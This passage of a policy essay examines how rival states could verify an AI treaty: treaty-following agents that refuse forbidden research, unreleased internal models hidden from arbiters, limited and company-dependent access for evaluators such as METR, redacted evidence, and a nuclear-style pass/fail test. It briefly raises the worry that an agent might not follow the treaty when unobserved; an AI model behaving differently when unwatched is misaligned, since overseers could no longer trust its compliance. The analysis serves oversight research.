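The weakening also affects the main idea in *Treaty-Following AI*, that states could build AI agents to refuse any instruction that would breach a particular treaty. Agents now do much of AI research, so their refusal to help build a forbidden system would be a real obstacle to building one. But each refusal would depend on the agent's own reading of "AGI", and a rival would have to trust that the agent was following the treaty when nobody was watching.

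### Models that nobody outside has tested

When people argued in September about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the AGI Society pointed out that a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model had found the Navier–Stokes proof. A treaty arbiter who had tested Astra, the product on sale, would have tested the wrong system. Outsiders learned of the stronger model because OpenAI chose to announce the proof. A state hiding a breach would have kept quiet or published the proof under a mathematician's name.

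机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best model on the market. OpenAI's published curve also ends with an unreleased model from November.

Leaving out internal models can change what outsiders conclude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times and made that argument much harder to sustain.

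An arbiter would therefore need a rule about which model to judge and when. One option is the date when a model becomes available to most of a company's staff, which METR used to place unreleased models on its timeline, according to Brinsa. But a secret project with a few dozen users might never have such a date.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The best reply to all this is that companies have begun to give outsiders more information and access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy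 Accenture are also evaluators.

METR (2026) had ten business days to test the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary METR published. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models and read their reasoning. The four companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no control over its conclusions.

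In METR's fullest investigation, staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using scores for unreleased models, training data and about 15 interviews. Brinsa reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's threshold of two is well inside that range, so even evaluators with unusual access could not say for certain whether the company had crossed it.

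The public has less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". I find this reason hard to dismiss, and it is a much stronger reason to withhold evidence from a Chinese inspector than from an American reader.

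A rival state would also have no evaluator of its own choosing. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, but no Chinese laboratory. It belongs to a consortium run by the US government's standards agency, so Beijing would be unlikely to treat it as neutral. A rival also could not count on evaluators keeping their access, which depends on the companies' consent. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. None of these arrangements gives outsiders access to military laboratories.

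Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict between proof and secrecy. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could measure a sealed container and show only a green or red light, depending on whether it held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector did not see the warhead's design. The three never put the system into use, but engineers could build something like it for AI, with a test that ran inside the developer's data centre and released only a pass or a fail. The two governments would have to agree on the test and the passing score beforehand, and the result would apply only to the model that the developer had connected.
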